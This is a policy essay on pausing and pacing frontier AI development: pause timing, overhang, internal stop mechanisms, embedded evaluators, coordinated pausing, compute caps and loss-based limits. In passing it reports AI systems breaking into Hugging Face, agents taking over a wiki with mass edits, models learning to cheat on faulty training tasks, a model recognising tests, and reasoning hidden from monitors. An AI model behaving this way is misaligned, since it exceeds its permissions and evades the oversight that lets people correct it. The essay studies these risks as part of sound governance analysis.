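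*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Moving computing power from customers to safety research does not change when new capabilities arrive. If the company does this early, while most of the danger still lies ahead, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it started lower. The best rule that also cuts capability research lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

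This suggests that a company can improve safety substantially without any delay, though doing so leaves its customers worse off. It doesn't show that long delays are useless, because Gan caps how long any capability can be delayed. In Gan's model of a three-company race, a rule that applied to all the companies made the dangerous period almost four times as long and removed most of the risk.

People outside the companies could use the time too. Amodei wants more public debate about how society uses AI, and Carlsmith adds that governments could strengthen the means of restraining AI development. The pauses of 2026 were too short for much of either. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) urges outside researchers to start developing ways to measure AI progress and companies' use of computing power now. This work doesn't require a pause.

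### Should a pause come early or late?

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to learn about alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Researchers can learn much more about what goes wrong from current models, so a month of work on them is worth more.

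The philosopher Nick Bostrom also favours a late pause. In a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, which Carlsmith summarises, Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today, many of whom will die waiting for an AI that might have extended their lives. He concludes that a slowdown should last a few years at most and come once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe.

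A simplified version of the argument shows what it depends on. Let r be the risk that superintelligence kills everyone if developers build it now, m the risk of dying from something else in the next year, and d the amount by which a year of safety work would lower r. Building now gives a person a 1 − r chance of survival. Waiting a year gives (1 − m)(1 − r + d), so waiting is better when

d > m(1 − r)/(1 − m).

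The table shows how many percentage points the risk from AI would have to fall in a year to justify waiting, if a safe superintelligence would remove all other risks of death.

| Other risk per year (m) | If r is 20% | If r is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, Carlsmith's figure for other disasters that could destroy civilisation | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.75%, Carlsmith's figure for an individual's death | 0.6 | 0.15 |
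| 2.5%, Bostrom's figure for an individual's death | 2.1 | 0.5 |

Bostrom gets 2.5% by assuming people have 40 years left on average. Carlsmith divides the 60 million annual deaths by the world's population, which seems the better guide to a delay of a year or two. He also thinks leaving out future generations is a glaring moral omission. Counting them favours the first row, where even slow progress in safety justifies waiting.

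Carlsmith answers the objection that a delay sacrifices AI's benefits by arguing that early safety work could easily lower the risk by a percentage point a year, and that less dangerous AI could provide some of the benefits in the meantime. The sacrifice is still real. Amodei's father, for example, died of a disease that became curable a few years later. At Carlsmith's figure of 0.75% a year, the 126 days gained from a 60-day wait are worth having if they lower the risk by about 0.26 points. But nobody has measured how fast safety work lowers the risk, and both sides of the argument depend on that rate. If safety progress stalls, waiting for something like a formal proof of safety could do more harm than good.

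Supporters of an early pause worry that a late one may never happen. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Jurkovic also thinks that in many scenarios avoiding catastrophe will require a pause or aggressive pacing within the same period. Lifland wants to pause at once, partly to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. Carlsmith adds that if AI makes biological weapons easier to build, a later pause will be more dangerous, which is a reason to pause sooner.

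The best argument against pausing early is that a company that uses three months of its lead now won't have them later, when the models are more dangerous and researchers can learn more from them. Lifland's proposal partly avoids this problem, because an international agreement wouldn't depend on one company's lead.

The two sides are also closer than they were in 2023. If AI can replace the best researchers in 2027, "early" and "late" may be only months apart. If progress is as slow as in ronbodkin's version, companies have longer to choose.

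### What if less careful rivals move ahead?

Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Carlsmith agrees that this is a real danger, and thinks people concerned about AI safety have often been unwilling to admit it. But he doesn't think it always justifies rushing.

In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if a rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Holding back therefore raises the risk by 10 points if the rival rushes, but lowers it by 40 points if the rival also holds back. Counting only survival, holding back is better if the rival has more than a 20% chance of doing the same. A country that also cares a great deal about who wins would need a higher chance.

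A leader can still use its lead to slow down, since it stays ahead while doing so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions. That is a stronger argument for a rule covering all American companies than for one company stopping alone, because that company's American rivals would overtake it within months.

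Häggström thinks a company should stop whatever its competitors do, because anyone on course to destroy the world should delay or avoid doing so. Carlsmith accepts this as one possible reason to drop out of the race, and notes that the company could still publish safety research for others to use. But the companies that stay in would go on creating the same danger.

### Does a pause store up progress?

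A pause may also lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. If companies stop training large models but keep improving their methods and buying chips, the first training run after the pause can use all of that progress at once. Researchers call this stored-up progress an overhang.

Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that starts six weeks late performs as well as one that starts on time with 13% more computing power. If only large runs were halted for two years, a run started afterwards would perform as well as one started on time with eight times as much. The overhang is therefore the same effect that makes Anthropic's six-week delay so short in the AI Futures model.

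The size of the overhang, meaning the progress that builds up during a pause and is released when it ends, depends on which activities stop. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes delaying the use of new models inside a company while letting training continue, partly to avoid an overhang. A pause that also took away researchers' computing power would create a smaller overhang, because they need that power for experiments.

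Carlsmith takes the danger seriously, but thinks the worry assumes one long pause after which the race resumes unchanged. He prefers safety standards that apply again at each new level of capability, so that developers would have to use the stored-up progress in steps, with time to test each one. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* goes further and questions whether the last stage of AI development would be gradual even without a pause. The post argues that if it were gradual because extra intelligence brought sharply diminishing returns, AI would also be less dangerous.

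Better methods also limit how long a pause can last. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. At the fast end of their range, where the computing power required halves every five months, the project with a tenth would need only 17 months. Research might slow during a pause, but AI could also speed it up. Carlsmith concludes that limits on computing power could hold for at least a few years, but doubts they could hold for decades.

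## How can one company keep the ability to stop?

Long before a test result arrives, a company can settle how much it would lose by stopping and who would make that decision, even though it can't choose how close its rivals are. OpenAI and Anthropic have both begun to build such measures into their plans, mostly since the summer of 2026.

### Deciding again on written evidence

Work usually goes ahead unless somebody objects, but at a decision point it stops unless the people in charge approve the next stage based on written evidence. This counters escalation of commitment, because managers have to make a new decision instead of defending an old one. It also puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead, something NASA's managers failed to do on the night before the Challenger launch.

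OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, 日本時事新聞 reports. Internal deployment is a big step because the model no longer works in isolation. Staff use it for their ordinary work, and it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code.

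A safety case can supply the evidence for such a review. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes three arguments a developer might make: the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the safeguards would prevent one, or the model wouldn't use its capabilities to cause one. The first argument stops working as models become more capable. A safety case also holds only under particular conditions, so a case for training a model offline doesn't justify giving it to staff.

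In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. A company can use those conditions as rules for stopping, written before anyone knows which will matter. OpenAI also says it has treated models as past a capability threshold when it couldn't rule out that they were. But the framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has released, and OpenAI decides which risks are acceptable.

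The people who write a safety case often want the training run to go ahead. OpenAI's September guidelines therefore require a "dissent report", according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Another member of the team looks for holes in the argument and estimates the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. Because objecting is somebody's job, it no longer depends on an engineer being brave enough to speak up. But the dissenter is still a colleague, and the training team doesn't have to convince them.

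Safety cases for AI are also immature. OpenAI calls them "an aspirational north star" and admits they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still describes the debate about them as nascent.

Even a strict review fails if the dangerous model never goes through it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI had underestimated what the model that broke into Hugging Face could do, so it wasn't monitoring it. Any rule that applies only above a certain level of ability can miss a model in this way. Decision points can also be too far apart. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites an ability that emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computing, and argues that a threefold increase or less could change the risks.

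According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic has in effect made the start of its next pretraining run a decision point and would postpone the run again if necessary. This restrains its managers only if they have already written down what security they need.

### Who may stop a run?

Under OpenAI's guidelines, the reviewers of a safety case include the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run. If each has a 50% chance of recognising a dangerous run and they judge independently, the chance that at least one vetoes it is 1 − 0.5³, or 88%. If a majority had to agree, the chance would be 50%. Single vetoes also stop more sound runs. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of sound runs, together they stop 14%.

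The 88% depends on the reviewers being independent. If all three are worried about the same release date, they may well make the same mistake, and the second and third vetoes add little. OpenAI tries to correct for this by holding the leaders of a run accountable for its safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to be careful, but it won't outweigh the schedule if the same reviews reward them more for finishing on time. The pay and promotion of at least one person with a veto shouldn't depend on the release date.

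Boards can help with slower decisions. At OpenAI, a safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees decisions at all three stages, and the guidelines give it access to the safety cases. At Anthropic, the board and the independent trust must both approve certain risk reports. But boards rely on managers for information. The OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023 also shows the risk of acting without the staff's support.

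No board can react within minutes. In OpenAI's September incident, human reviewers saw the alert quickly, but 日本時事新聞 reports that the work stopped only two and a half hours later. OpenAI has since described a 35-second stop that works through a central "Control Room", even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. This shortens the mechanical part of a stop, but people may still take hours to give the order.

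For that reason, OpenAI's guidelines also call for a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This protects against inattention, but not against somebody who reads the alert and wrongly dismisses it, as some of Anthropic's reviewers did with warnings about faulty training tasks.

### Time and computing power in reserve

Slack is time or computing power that a company sets aside for repairs. If a repair fits within that reserve, the company can make it without missing an announced date or breaking a computing contract.

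Suppose a company plans 12 weeks of pretraining, 6 weeks of reinforcement learning and 2 weeks of final tests. It could release the model after 20 weeks, but it promises customers a release after 26, which leaves 6 weeks in reserve. The first decision point comes after pretraining, and the second after the final tests.

| What the company finds | Decision point | Repair | Effect on the promised date |
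|---|---|---|---|
| A filter lets dangerous questions through | Second | 1 week to fix, 1 to retest | None, with 4 weeks left |
| Faulty tasks in the second half of reinforcement learning taught the model to cheat | Second | 3 weeks of training, 2 of tests | None, with 1 week left |
| The tasks were faulty throughout | Second | 6 weeks of training, 2 of tests | 2 weeks late |
| The last 4 weeks of pretraining used bad data | First | 4 weeks of pretraining | None, with 2 weeks left |
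| The same bad data | Second | 4 weeks of pretraining, 6 of reinforcement learning, 2 of tests | 6 weeks late |

The bad data takes three times as long to repair if the company finds it at the second decision point instead of the first, so testing a checkpoint carefully before reinforcement learning is worth a good deal of reserve time. Even a reserve that is too small helps. With six weeks in reserve, a company that needs eight weeks for a repair is two weeks late instead of eight, so it has less reason to ignore the alarm.

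If the tests find nothing, the company can release the model in week 20. The reserve then has little downside beyond the later promised date, though a rival might win some customers by promising an earlier one.

Managers will be tempted to use the reserve for ordinary delays. If they use it to cover a three-week overrun in pretraining, the company can no longer repair the cheating on time. Someone outside the project should have to approve any use of the reserve, and should approve it only for safety repairs.

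The company also needs chips to make use of the time. By week 21, the training chips may already be assigned to the next model. A company could keep some chips in reserve and, until it needs them, rent them out on terms that let it take them back at short notice, or use them for customers' less urgent work. It would earn less from them this way than from a long contract. A company as short of computing power as Anthropic was in 2026 will find it hard to leave any capacity uncommitted.

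Rights to cancel or resell help with a different problem, which is paying for chips that a company no longer needs. Cancelling is too slow for a short pause, since even the 90 days' notice in Anthropic's SpaceX contract is longer than any of the 2026 pauses with a known end. For a pause of a few weeks, the company needs to be able to move or resell capacity within days. The right to cancel matters more if a halt might last a year.

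OpenAI's monitoring is another kind of reserve. Constantin reports that OpenAI now requires it for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, despite its 20% overhead. A team in a hurry therefore can't save time by switching it off.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators make it harder for a company to abandon its rules quietly. They could also give rivals reason to believe a pause is real. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Unlike those supervisors, who have a regulator's powers, the evaluators mainly check and report.

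In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access close to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR has six people at Anthropic, with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk directly to staff.

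The announcements are less clear about what the evaluators may publish. Amodei promised in September that evaluators could publish without Anthropic's editorial control, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company has no veto over METR's conclusions. But EconoTimes reports that Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

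METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research, which METR had started before October, was heavily redacted, but METR freely published its main conclusions about risk. It could also disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the conclusions themselves.

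According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research lets OpenAI ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish something based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

That rule could hide evidence about deadlines in particular. If a manager tells an engineer to finish a test by Friday whatever happens, the engineer's memory may be the only record of that instruction. Logs would show that the test was short, but not why.

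Some evaluators are also more independent than others. Anthropic thinks evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR takes no payment for this work. Accenture, which will also evaluate Anthropic's models, is paid by businesses and governments to help them use AI. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled way to fund such work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

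Staff often know about a problem before any evaluator does. In September Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and publicly accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Several current Anthropic employees, including Evan Hubinger, supported Coxon. People at Anthropic can evidently voice general fears and keep their jobs, but voicing general fears is easier than accusing a named manager of rushing a particular training run.

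OpenAI's disclosure policy lets any employee propose making an incident public. If colleagues disagree, the company's own Safety Advisory Group decides. According to Nolan, OpenAI had earlier failed to disclose an episode in which its agents took over a German programming wiki and made more than 15,000 edits, and outside researchers uncovered it. A company that wants warnings in time should promise in writing, before any dispute, that staff may take safety concerns to the embedded evaluators without punishment.

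### Rehearsing a stop

A company that has never halted a training run doesn't know what will go wrong when it does. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its frontier safety policy from 2023, included "safety drills" to test how the company's culture would hold up in an emergency. A useful drill would have staff halt a real training run without advance warning, and would time how long they take to give the order and then to restart from a checkpoint.

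Drills can also reduce dependence on the current model. Anthropic's research would run about 40% slower without AI, according to the estimate derived earlier from METR's figures. A full day without AI every three months would therefore set research back by less than two days a year, and staff would keep some practice at working without it. Managers will probably want to cancel the drill when a release is close, though they would learn the most from it then.

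Staged releases provide similar practice with customers. If a company offers a new model to a few of them first and keeps the old one running, it can withdraw the new model and those customers can go back to the old one. Withdrawing a model becomes harder as more customers build products on it, and impossible once the company publishes the weights.

Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo its effects on its successor, since it may have written the successor's training data or graded its answers. In its guidelines, OpenAI asks developers to track such uses so that they can undo the effects of a misaligned model, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports. Without those records, a company that wants to be sure the effects are gone may have to discard the successor as well.

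### Does good practice spread?

All these measures put a careful company at some disadvantage if its rivals don't adopt them. Amodei's answer is the "race to the top", in which responsible companies attract better staff and so push others to copy them. He says that when recruits tell rivals which practice won them over, those rivals "almost without fail" become much more interested in it. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

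Embedded evaluators are a good test of whether one company's practice spreads to others. On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to them, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI signed its agreements nine weeks later, but they gave evaluators narrower access than Altman had promised, so the practice spread in a weaker form. Recruitment may not have been the reason, since both companies had also signed a White House accord that called for outside evaluators.

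Recruits can only ask for what they can see. They will notice evaluators in the office, but probably not a six-week reserve in a schedule. The mechanism also needs a company they consider responsible, and Coxon had worked at the two leading candidates and rejected both. Weaker practices may spread too. OpenAI added an exception to its safety policy for cases where rivals are careless six months after Anthropic widened its own, though OpenAI may have reached the idea independently.

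Amodei admits that although Anthropic has more influence when it leads, its leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore drawing others into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate, so he doesn't think the first race is worth the second.

Suppose that by leading, Anthropic brings dangerous AI forward by six months. If a year of safety work lowers the risk by one percentage point, a rate Carlsmith thinks is easily achievable, losing those six months adds half a point to the risk. To outweigh that, Anthropic's example would have to lower the risk across the industry by more than half a point. Only the influence Anthropic gains from being first counts, because it would still have the rest if it were second. Nobody has measured how much risk leading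 adds or how much the extra influence removes.

Amodei agrees that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. So the strategy gives Anthropic some reason to value its lead, but only a weak reason to refuse a pause that might end that lead.

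## What rules could slow all the companies in one country together?

When a company slows down alone, a rival may overtake it. A law can remove most of that danger within one country by slowing the company's domestic rivals too. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a company choosing alone always does better by carrying on. Once a rule binds both companies, neither can gain by carrying on while the other stops, and each prefers both stopping to both carrying on. So a company that would never stop by itself has good reason to support the rule.

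The rule also lowers K, which is what a company loses by acting on an alarm. In the example from the first section, a race raised K from 20 to 70, enough to make the company ignore the alarm. If the rivals have to stop too, K falls back towards 20, as long as the company trusts them to obey.

### Coordinated pausing

An early design came from the research organisation GovAI in 2023, when Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed tying pauses to test results. Their scheme has five steps:

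1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and on similar ones.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work too.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once it meets a safety threshold, which may need to be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

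The pause covers training, release and the publication of related research. Developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use, so they couldn't publish the weights of any frontier model. Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as a "similar" model. A narrow definition would let rivals carry on almost as before, while a single failed test would halt the whole industry if the definition is broad.

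They describe four versions of the scheme.

| Version | What makes companies comply | Who checks | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers | Each company |
| Agreement between developers | A contract with penalties | The other developers | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | A contract with the same auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
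| Law | Fines | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett found the shared auditor particularly promising because companies might accept it and its tests would be consistent. If each developer hired its own auditor, a developer that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up. But a company can pay the penalty under any contract and carry on, and one that expects to win a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars might well do so.

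Part of the third version now exists, since METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. The third version would also require companies to stop, but neither company has announced that it would pause if METR found something dangerous at the other.

### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

Alaga and Schuett worried most about competition law, though they left the legal analysis to specialists. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to produce less as seriously as price-fixing. A good motive does little to defend such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court said such arguments should be made to Congress.

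American companies have had less official guidance since December 2024, when the two federal agencies that enforce competition law withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. European law gives competitors somewhat more room to cooperate. In 1999, the European Commission allowed washing-machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models, because the benefits outweighed the loss of choice.

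Several routes are legally safer than a direct agreement. Each company can decide alone to adopt the same limit. Kaplan (2026), describing OpenAI's idea of common limits on training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that labs could use the measure "individually", perhaps choosing the word carefully. Companies could also sign separate contracts with a third party. American courts can treat a set of matching contracts as one agreement if each company signed knowing that the others would, so this may not avoid the legal risk, although Alaga and Schuett imagined that it would.

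The government can also exempt companies from antitrust law. In 2020, the US used the Defense Production Act to let makers of medical supplies coordinate during the pandemic. A law that sets the pace directly is legally safer still, because companies that obey it aren't making an agreement with each other. They are also allowed to lobby for it together.

### Testing, with power to block a model

In September 2026, Amodei proposed embedding evaluators, having industry and democratic governments jointly control the pace of development, and coordinating with China while keeping export controls. The November essay outlines a law combining risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

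Lifland quotes the main provisions. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies, or outsiders they license, would test the models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its training, internal use or release.

A power that covered only releases would miss some of the most capable models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that in November, the strongest model in use inside Anthropic scored 186.3 on the company's version of a general index of AI ability, while its best public model scored 179.4. That 6.9-point gap is larger than the 4.7-point gain from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

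Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary decisions, but such a process could be too slow. Late training can take less than two weeks, as it did for the K2 Team, so a regulator that took a month to decide would be too late. The regulator would need the power to halt a run first and hear the company's arguments afterwards, as the aviation authorities did when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX.

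### A waiting period before a new model does research

Amodei would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and would let an agency extend the wait substantially. Anthropic is trying the same idea with its own 14-day rule. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests six months, and Lifland and colleagues suggested perhaps nine. A freeze would go further and bar companies from using any model above a chosen level of ability for AI research.

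The effect of a required waiting period depends on when it starts. If the wait applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", a company could make many small improvements and never have to wait. SB 27, a California bill from December 2026, avoids this by counting the wait from the last change to the model's weights. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a company could still train, test and sell the model during the wait, and use it for safety and security work.

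The bill's waiting period also discourages repairs. Suppose the wait is 60 days and a company finds a fault on day 50. If it retrains the model, it has to wait another 60 days, so it may prefer to leave the fault alone or hide it behind a filter. A regulator could exempt repairs that don't make a model more capable, but someone would have to check that each repair meets that condition.

The bill also exempts models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations. Lifland and colleagues, who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, think this exemption could make the wait nearly useless. Training methods improve so fast that a new model under this limit can probably beat the larger, older models that a wait of several months would allow.

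### Caps on computing for AI research

A research cap limits the share of its computing that a company may use to make models more capable. Larsen and Dean propose that each company log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, and that an independent auditor check them. They illustrate the change with these round figures, which don't quite add up to 100%.

| Use of computing | Before the cap | After the cap |
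|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The cap also counts the computing used for customers' conversations that the company later trains on. With that included, capability research takes up 66% of the company's computing before the cap and 20% after it. Larsen and Dean used a limit of 15% to estimate a delay of about a year. If the government lowered the cap to that level, capability research would have less than a quarter of the computing it had before the cap.

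But a percentage limit allows more research computing as companies buy more chips. Cutting research's share of a company's computing from 66% to 15% reduces its research computing by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total computing tripled every year, its research computing would return to the old level in about 16 months. Westover's suggested limit of 10% of what companies spend on computing at the end of 2026 doesn't have this problem, because it is a fixed amount.

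Companies would have a strong incentive to label capability research as something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss capability research. They note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. Larsen and Dean count any work with some capability benefit, even if it also improves safety. This closes a loophole, but some useful alignment research would then have to compete with capability research for the same 15%.

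In August, Lifland and colleagues proposed a way around the labelling problem. Companies would spend at least 70% of their computing on customers and 25% on safety research, and would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company would gain little from secretly using that share to improve its models if its rivals could read how it did so. There may also be little downside to fixing the share before anybody knows how well the safety research will work. That is the result in Gan's model, unless the research also makes models more capable.

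Larsen and Dean admit that a determined company could cheat their basic method. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with extra checks. If that means 6% of all the company's computing, a company that reports 15% could be using 21%, or 40% more than the law allows. That is substantial cheating, but still far below 66%.

Caps on AI R&D compute and waiting periods before deployment work well together, because a cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period matters more later, once models do most of the research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both.

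### Permission to proceed only on a safety case

The remaining design lets a developer proceed only if outside auditors accept its safety case. Otherwise, the developer has to stop until it addresses their concerns. This looks like the most sensible rule, since it stops dangerous work without stopping safe work.

Westover, writing for the AI Futures Project, argues that a rule that only blocks dangerous deployments would fail even if auditors could identify them perfectly. A company could get close to building a dangerous model without deploying it, and somebody could steal the method. Waiting until a model is dangerous is also risky because stopping may be harder than expected. And a promise to stop later is less convincing to other companies and countries than slowing down now.

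No such magic box exists. Westover thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. The auditors would therefore have to rely on their own judgement, under great pressure to let the work continue, and companies would go on as before with the auditors' approval. A cap leaves less room for this pressure because counting chips is much easier than judging whether a model is trustworthy.

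This is a good argument for starting with caps. OpenAI calls safety cases aspirational, and the one for its September training run rested on a false assumption. But a cap slows careful and careless companies equally and gives them no reason to choose safer methods. In August, Lifland and colleagues called a legal ceiling on risk their best guess at the ideal system, once outside assessors are ready to enforce it. Their example was an existential risk below 1% a month, but 1% a month would add up to about 11% a year, so a ceiling meant to last would have to be much lower.

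A cap can set the overall speed while a safety case governs a particular step, such as giving a model internet access.

### What should a rule measure?

Any rule for frontier models needs a way to identify them, and lawmakers have mostly used the amount of computing that went into training. The Californian and New York laws on frontier models set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 fall below it, including some that advanced the frontier. He thinks that even a developer with no limits on its speed might be able to stay at the frontier without crossing the threshold in any single training run, according to 机器之心. Since June, Anthropic has asked for the threshold to be lowered to 10²⁵.

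Training methods have improved so much that the size of a single training run is no longer a good guide to how capable the model will be. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* adds that the same amount of computing produces different gains in ability depending on the kind of training. But Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies use so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. His evidence therefore counts against thresholds based on a single training run, including the exemption in SB 27, but not against a cap on all the computing that a company uses for research.

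OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), instead proposes limits based on pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Better models have lower loss. Developers would commit not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that OpenAI's loss has been falling by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, seven times as fast as before. At that rate, it would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after November and 0.68 after about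 four months, in early 2027, which would leave companies very little time to agree on a limit.

Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss misses everything a model learns later, in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's own models show this clearly.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
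| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

Companies could also make the loss look worse at little cost, since customers don't pay for low loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinitely bad loss by this measure but could be extremely capable. The two companies' published figures aren't directly comparable either. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word, which makes each piece easier to predict.

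Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. Of four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining scored better in an automated check for misaligned behaviour. However, the model that scored best was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. Stronger pretraining is also risky because such models can do more reasoning without writing it down where monitors can read it.

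Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss would be better than nothing and could serve as a first standard for others to improve. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model's abilities, its skill at evading monitors, and how much AI is speeding up research. A combination of measures is harder to cheat than any one number, but also harder to write into law.

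### What is law, and what people have only proposed

By early December 2026, no American law set a maximum speed for AI development. The measures in force mostly make companies disclose information.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Publishing safety plans and reporting serious incidents | Law in California, with a similar law in New York |
| Security review by the US government 30 days before release | Voluntary, under a June 2026 executive order |
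| Outside evaluators across the industry | Encouraged by a White House accord |
| Power to block training, release or internal use | Proposed by Amodei |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Proposed by Amodei |
| Waiting period and research cap | Introduced as a bill in California, with the numbers left blank |
| Limits on pretraining loss | Proposed by Pachocki |

In June 2026, OpenAI said that governments should make the final decisions about the pace of AI development, which "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" (MLex, 2026). It wanted a federal framework based on the state laws, and a stronger role for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This is a reasonable view of who has the right to decide, but a company can sincerely hold it and still race until the government acts. Altman's later promise to act alone in the meantime was therefore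 an important addition.

Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk all supported Amodei's September call for a slower pace, but White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* found policymakers divided. OpenAI has since written that "confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress". Its president, Greg Brockman, has described a limited "defenders window" for strengthening critical systems before powerful means of attack spread. Drawing on this idea, OpenAI says in the same statement that lawmakers have a similarly short time to set lasting safeguards.

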